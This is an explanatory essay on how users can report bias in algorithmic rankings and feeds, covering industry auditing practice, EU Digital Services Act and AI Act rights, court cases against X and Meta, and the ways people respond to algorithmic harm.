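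The test can miss the harm completely if the harmed group is less likely to report it. Suppose users over 50 get bad recommendations 1.4 times as often as the average user, but their report-to-incidence ratio is only 0.7 times the average. Their over-representation is then 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so they send slightly less than their share of reports and no sequential test will flag them. To guard against this, the administrator could put the same questions to a random sample of users, including those who have never complained.

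## What happens after a user reports bias?

A report of bias can change a ranking only if it reaches someone who can change it, usually an employee of the company that runs it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 12 people from nine technology companies who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour in AI systems. Some worked on search or recommender systems. All 12 were in the United States, most worked for large companies, and all cared about the problem. Three did the work on their own initiative, as fairness wasn't part of their job. Reports are probably less likely to change a ranking at companies where nobody does this work.

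### Inside the company

Four of the 12 had built ways for people to report problems while using a product. More often, teams recruited users to test a system, and all 12 said they had trouble reaching the right people. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. One American company with few Asian employees wanted to know whether its labels for the sea between Japan and Korea might offend people, but it struggled to find Japanese and Korean users to ask. A team working on image search tried to list the groups it should recruit but was overwhelmed by the number of possible combinations of traits.

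The reports often lacked the detail a team needed. Clearer instructions would help, but half of the interviewees worried about leading users towards biases the team already suspected. A user asked "Is this result biased against women?" may not mention that it shows no disabled people.

Combining reports is also difficult. Suppose 100 people judge a set of search results, and four of them belong to a group that the results stereotype. If only those four object, the results pass by 96 votes to 4. In ordinary data labelling, a team might discard the four as unreliable. To see that the whole group objected, the team has to know who belongs to it, and all 12 said that privacy and legal concerns made this information hard to get.

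Managers still want to know how many users a problem affects. One researcher couldn't say what percentage of users disliked their recommendations, and a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive". The same researcher needed large-scale evidence of a problem to get enough resources to test products with marginalised communities, but there was none because the company had never considered those communities as users. Users' stories do have some effect. Five of the 12 collected quotations to persuade colleagues, and one said that bad experiences moved business owners far more than graphs did.

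Eight of the 12 said companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One said that if researchers at a major institute and a student at a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to deal with the researchers first. Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside a product's target audience.

Companies also fear publicity. One team invited users to look for faults, and some of them posted the worst results on social media instead of reporting them. Another interviewee said a detailed report would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us". But publicity is often the only leverage users have, as with Twitter's image cropping. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a compromise from computer security, in which the person who finds a flaw keeps quiet for a fixed period and publishes it if the company hasn't fixed it by then. This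 would be harder with bias, because the user and the company may disagree about whether a ranking is now fair. They would need to agree at the start on how to measure fairness.

### What EU law gives a user

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to respond to some complaints, but its strongest rights for individuals concern content moderation. Under Article 17, a platform must give reasons when it removes or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. For example, X must give a woman an explanation if it hides her video because its software labels the video as a breach of the rules on violence. But Article 17 doesn't require an explanation if X's model puts the video low in the feed because it predicts few replies, even if the model systematically underestimates how many replies women's videos will get.

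Her rights to complain have the same limit. Article 20 gives her at least six months to contest a moderation decision with the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide her complaint. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified outside body, which charges her little or nothing but can't impose a solution. The table shows which rights also cover ordinary ranking, where no post is accused of breaking a rule.

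| Right | Who can use it | Does it cover bias in ordinary ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, complaints and dispute settlement (Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21) | Mainly people whose content a platform has restricted | No |
| Main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Anyone who reads the platform's terms | Yes, but only in general terms |
| A feed not based on profiling (Article 38) | Readers on very large platforms | Yes, but only for what they see themselves |
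| Access to platform data (Article 40) | Approved researchers | Yes, on very large platforms, if the research concerns a systemic risk |
| Complaint to an authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Anyone | Only if the system breaks the AI Act |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The person affected | Yes, for significant decisions based on high-risk systems |
| Discrimination law | Depends on the country | Yes, if the ranking unlawfully disadvantages a protected group |

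Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. It doesn't require them to disclose the weight of each criterion, as the 1984 order on airline reservation systems did. A woman could learn that a feed uses her industry and network, but not whether those signals work as proxies for her gender. Small companies are exempt from this duty and from Articles 20 and 21.

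Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed without profiling, and a court has already had to enforce this right. According to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the Dutch case about Meta's chronological feeds centred on how hard it was to find that option and save it permanently. Meta changed Facebook and Instagram for Dutch users in January 2026 but appealed. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that it lost in March. The appeal court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because the earlier limit was too weak an incentive, according to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The order covers only the Netherlands. It also does little for people who post, since changing their own feeds doesn't change where their posts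 appear in other people's.

Researchers can examine ordinary ranking more directly, because Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them request internal data to study systemic risks, including discrimination. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Users can't make such requests, so a user who suspects bias has to interest a researcher in investigating it. Platforms may also resist. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

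Users can also complain to a national regulator that a platform has broken the Digital Services Act. Complaints about X often matter most in Ireland, where its European subsidiary is based. *Elon Musk's X loses High Court challenge* (O'Loughlin, 2026) reports that X lost a legal challenge there in October 2026. The judge ruled that the media regulator may pass information from complaints to its supervisory unit, which may keep the complaints to identify possible future problems. A complaint can therefore still count as evidence later even if it does nothing for the person who made it, much as individual reports can when they are aggregated.

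The AI Act is more useful against job boards than against social feeds, because it treats AI for recruitment, including software that targets job advertisements, as high-risk. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affected them. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for this kind of high-risk system, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. They left Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but job seekers will find it hard to use until the classification applies. Article 85 lets anyone complain that a system breaks the Act, but few of the Act's rules apply to hiring tools yet.

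### Danny Mekić against X

Using these rights can take a lot of work, as Mekić's case shows. X hid his account in October 2023. Leerssen (2024) recounts in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that X first answered Mekić's emails with a general statement about its automated systems. X confirmed the restriction only in January 2024, in a letter from its lawyers.

Mekić represented himself in the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles claims of less than €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the days when X had hidden him. X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service and that its terms allowed it to limit features. The court held that a company can't reserve the right to suspend a paid service without a valid reason. It also pointed out that his roughly 20,000 followers were a tiny fraction of X's 64 million users, which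 suggests that being visible to non-followers mattered. X also argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but the court rejected this because Article 17 contains no such exception.

He won a second judgment under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court ordered X to give him the data it held about him or pay €4,000 a day. X then released its internal moderation notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) puts the share he received at about 10%.

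In April 2026 the appeal judges read the full notes themselves and decided section by section what X could hide. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X had to reveal labels from its moderation, spam and advertising systems because it couldn't show that telling this one user would cause any specific harm. It could withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots. This is a sensible response to the worry about gaming, because it protects the details that would help an attacker without hiding everything else.

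By then, two and a half years had passed since X hid the account. The Dutch consumer regulator had declined to act. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, state secretary for justice van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that an existing lawsuit can be one reason for the regulator not to act, and that enforcing the judgment was a matter for the two parties. Few users have Mekić's legal knowledge or would spend years on a claim for $1.87.

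Leerssen mentions a larger award of €27,279, which a Belgian member of the European Parliament won from Meta under privacy law over hidden limits on his visibility. But Mekić's case was unusually easy to prove, because anyone could search for his name and see that it was missing, and X eventually admitted the restriction. As Leerssen points out, a user whose posts appear lower in a feed can't run such a simple test. The women who suspected LinkedIn of favouring men were complaining about ordinary ranking, and they had no admission from the company.

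### The Facebook job advertisements

Two 2025 rulings on Facebook's job advertisements showed that discrimination law can apply to ordinary ranking. Global Witness gathered the evidence by buying the ads and recording who saw them. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Global Witness's tests in six countries led to four complaints by Dutch and French groups. According to MediaLaws, men made up 90.9% of the audience for ads for stereotypically male jobs across the countries tested, and women made up 78.6% for stereotypically female ones.

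In the Netherlands, Global Witness brought the complaint with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation. The two groups didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked, because the skewed audiences were enough to create the presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The ruling concerned indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Facebook's own delivery system produced the skew, so Meta's statement that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender doesn't answer the complaint.

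France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion after a complaint by Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It gave Meta three months to act against the discrimination, HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports. Meta rejected the decision, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Neither body's ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would, so the complainants may still have to sue.

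These cases did not begin with reports from the women who missed the ads. They depended on an organisation with money to buy ads and on the audience figures Facebook gives advertisers. Outsiders would find it harder to build a similar case about ordinary posts.

A company can also raise the problem itself. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected its matching algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned people. In 2023, the Dutch equality body decided the suspicion was justified, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). Unlike an individual user, Breeze could examine the app's matches.

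### The United States and Australia

American users have fewer rights of this kind. No federal law requires a platform to explain why it demoted a post, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over how they handle other people's content. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* describes a Canadian news site that lost its Facebook account and sued Meta for breach of contract, the type of claim that helped Mekić win. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Meta because it had acted as a publisher.

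Americans can also use discrimination law, at least for housing, jobs and credit. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook over disparities in how it delivered housing ads, and Facebook settled by agreeing to build a system to reduce them. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone. The Dutch and French rulings rest on that kind of evidence, so an American with similar figures may now need a private lawyer or a state agency.

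Australia is trying to change the feed instead of giving users more ways to complain about it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that in September the government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, with chronological order as the default. EU law requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling but lets them keep the profiled one as the default. The Australian plan would change the feed even for people who never open their settings, though platforms say people use chronological feeds less.

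A chronological default would remove many biases that come from predicting engagement, but it would still favour frequent posters. The experiment on X suggests it might not undo past effects either. It would also not help someone who suspects bias in a job board.

### When complaints fail

If neither the company nor the law helps, people find other ways to respond. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) identified 169 responses to algorithmic harm in 96 documented cases from around the world. They sorted the responses into nine types, according to whether people were protecting themselves, pressuring those who control the system, or strengthening their own position for later.

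| Response | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working around the harm | Protect | Searching for "lesbian wedding" in the expectation that "wedding" would show only straight couples |
| Taking legal action | Pressure | More than 600,000 Californians signing a proposal for a privacy law |
| Investigating further | Strengthen | Asking Rotterdam for the data behind a welfare-fraud score |
| Impairing the system | Protect and pressure | Amazon drivers covering AI cameras with stickers |
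| Depriving it of users or data | Protect and pressure | Logging out of Facebook for a week |
| Confusing it | Protect and pressure | Ride-hailing drivers switching off their apps together to raise fares |
| Complaining to people with more power | Protect and pressure | Bangladeshi users asking acquaintances at Facebook to restore their accounts |
| Publicising the harm | Pressure and strengthen | Students protesting against exam grades set by an algorithm |
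| Organising with others affected | Protect and strengthen | Chinese delivery workers sharing advice in chat groups |

Workarounds take effect fastest, but they don't change the system. Booking.com's guests, for example, could not push a hotel's score below the site's minimum. Leaving is also a poor option for people who depend on the system, such as a driver whose income comes from an app or a job seeker in a field where employers recruit on one site.

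Some people change a ranking by learning how it works. Johanna Burai saw only light-skinned hands in image searches for "hands", so she built a website about the problem and used a media campaign to bring it more links, which raised its position on Google. Many TikTok users liked, shared and commented on videos about social justice because they thought the platform was suppressing those videos. This partly corrected a bias if they were right, but if the videos had done badly for some other reason, it introduced a bias against creators without such a campaign.

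Public pressure can bring larger changes, as when the protests got the algorithm's exam grades replaced with teachers' grades. Those changes don't always last. Users' tests led Twitter to reconsider its cropping software, but after Elon Musk bought the company, he disbanded its AI ethics team. DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure which responses work best, and their collection leaves out people whose responses left no record.

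### Who should do the work?

The case for involving users is that they know things developers may not, and that they have a right to a say. One person Deng and colleagues interviewed worked on software for a language that nobody on the development team spoke. Another team had tried to understand Black artists' views by creating fictional artists, but realised that these reflected only what a group of white people imagined. Users also disagree about what makes recommendations suitably diverse, so a company that decides this alone is choosing for them.

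The people best placed to notice a harm have often already suffered from it. DeVrio and colleagues found that documented responses came largely from affected communities, such as people of colour and sexual minorities. Members of these communities must find the problem, relive it as they describe it, and explain it in terms a manager or official will accept. Deng and colleagues compare this with content moderation, where repeated exposure to abuse can cause lasting psychological harm.

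Much of the work is also unpaid. All 12 interviewees said they paid the people they recruited, but someone who presses a report button usually gets nothing, while the company gets a better product. A company can reasonably ask people for a minute of their time without payment if it acts on what they send, but not for weeks of testing. One team considered rewarding users who gave a lot of good feedback, but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good". Paying for each report could also attract weak reports.

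Even when a company pays the users it consults, one can still object that it gives them no power. The company usually chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. It might ask which recommendations are unfair when users think the product shouldn't exist, a possibility one interviewee raised. Rezk and colleagues cite research that found companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons. In that case, a consultation can make a product look accountable while changing little, and users who report privately give up the publicity that might have forced a change.

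Users should be involved in audits because developers deciding alone would miss harms that users notice, but users should not be responsible for the whole process. They are needed most to say what counts as harm and whether a repair is good enough. Once several people have described a plausible problem, the company should count the cases, because it has the logs and paid staff. It could commit in advance to answer by a certain date and to let an outsider check the result. Researchers could help by turning people's accounts into evidence that regulators accept, as Global Witness did for women who never knew which jobs they had missed.
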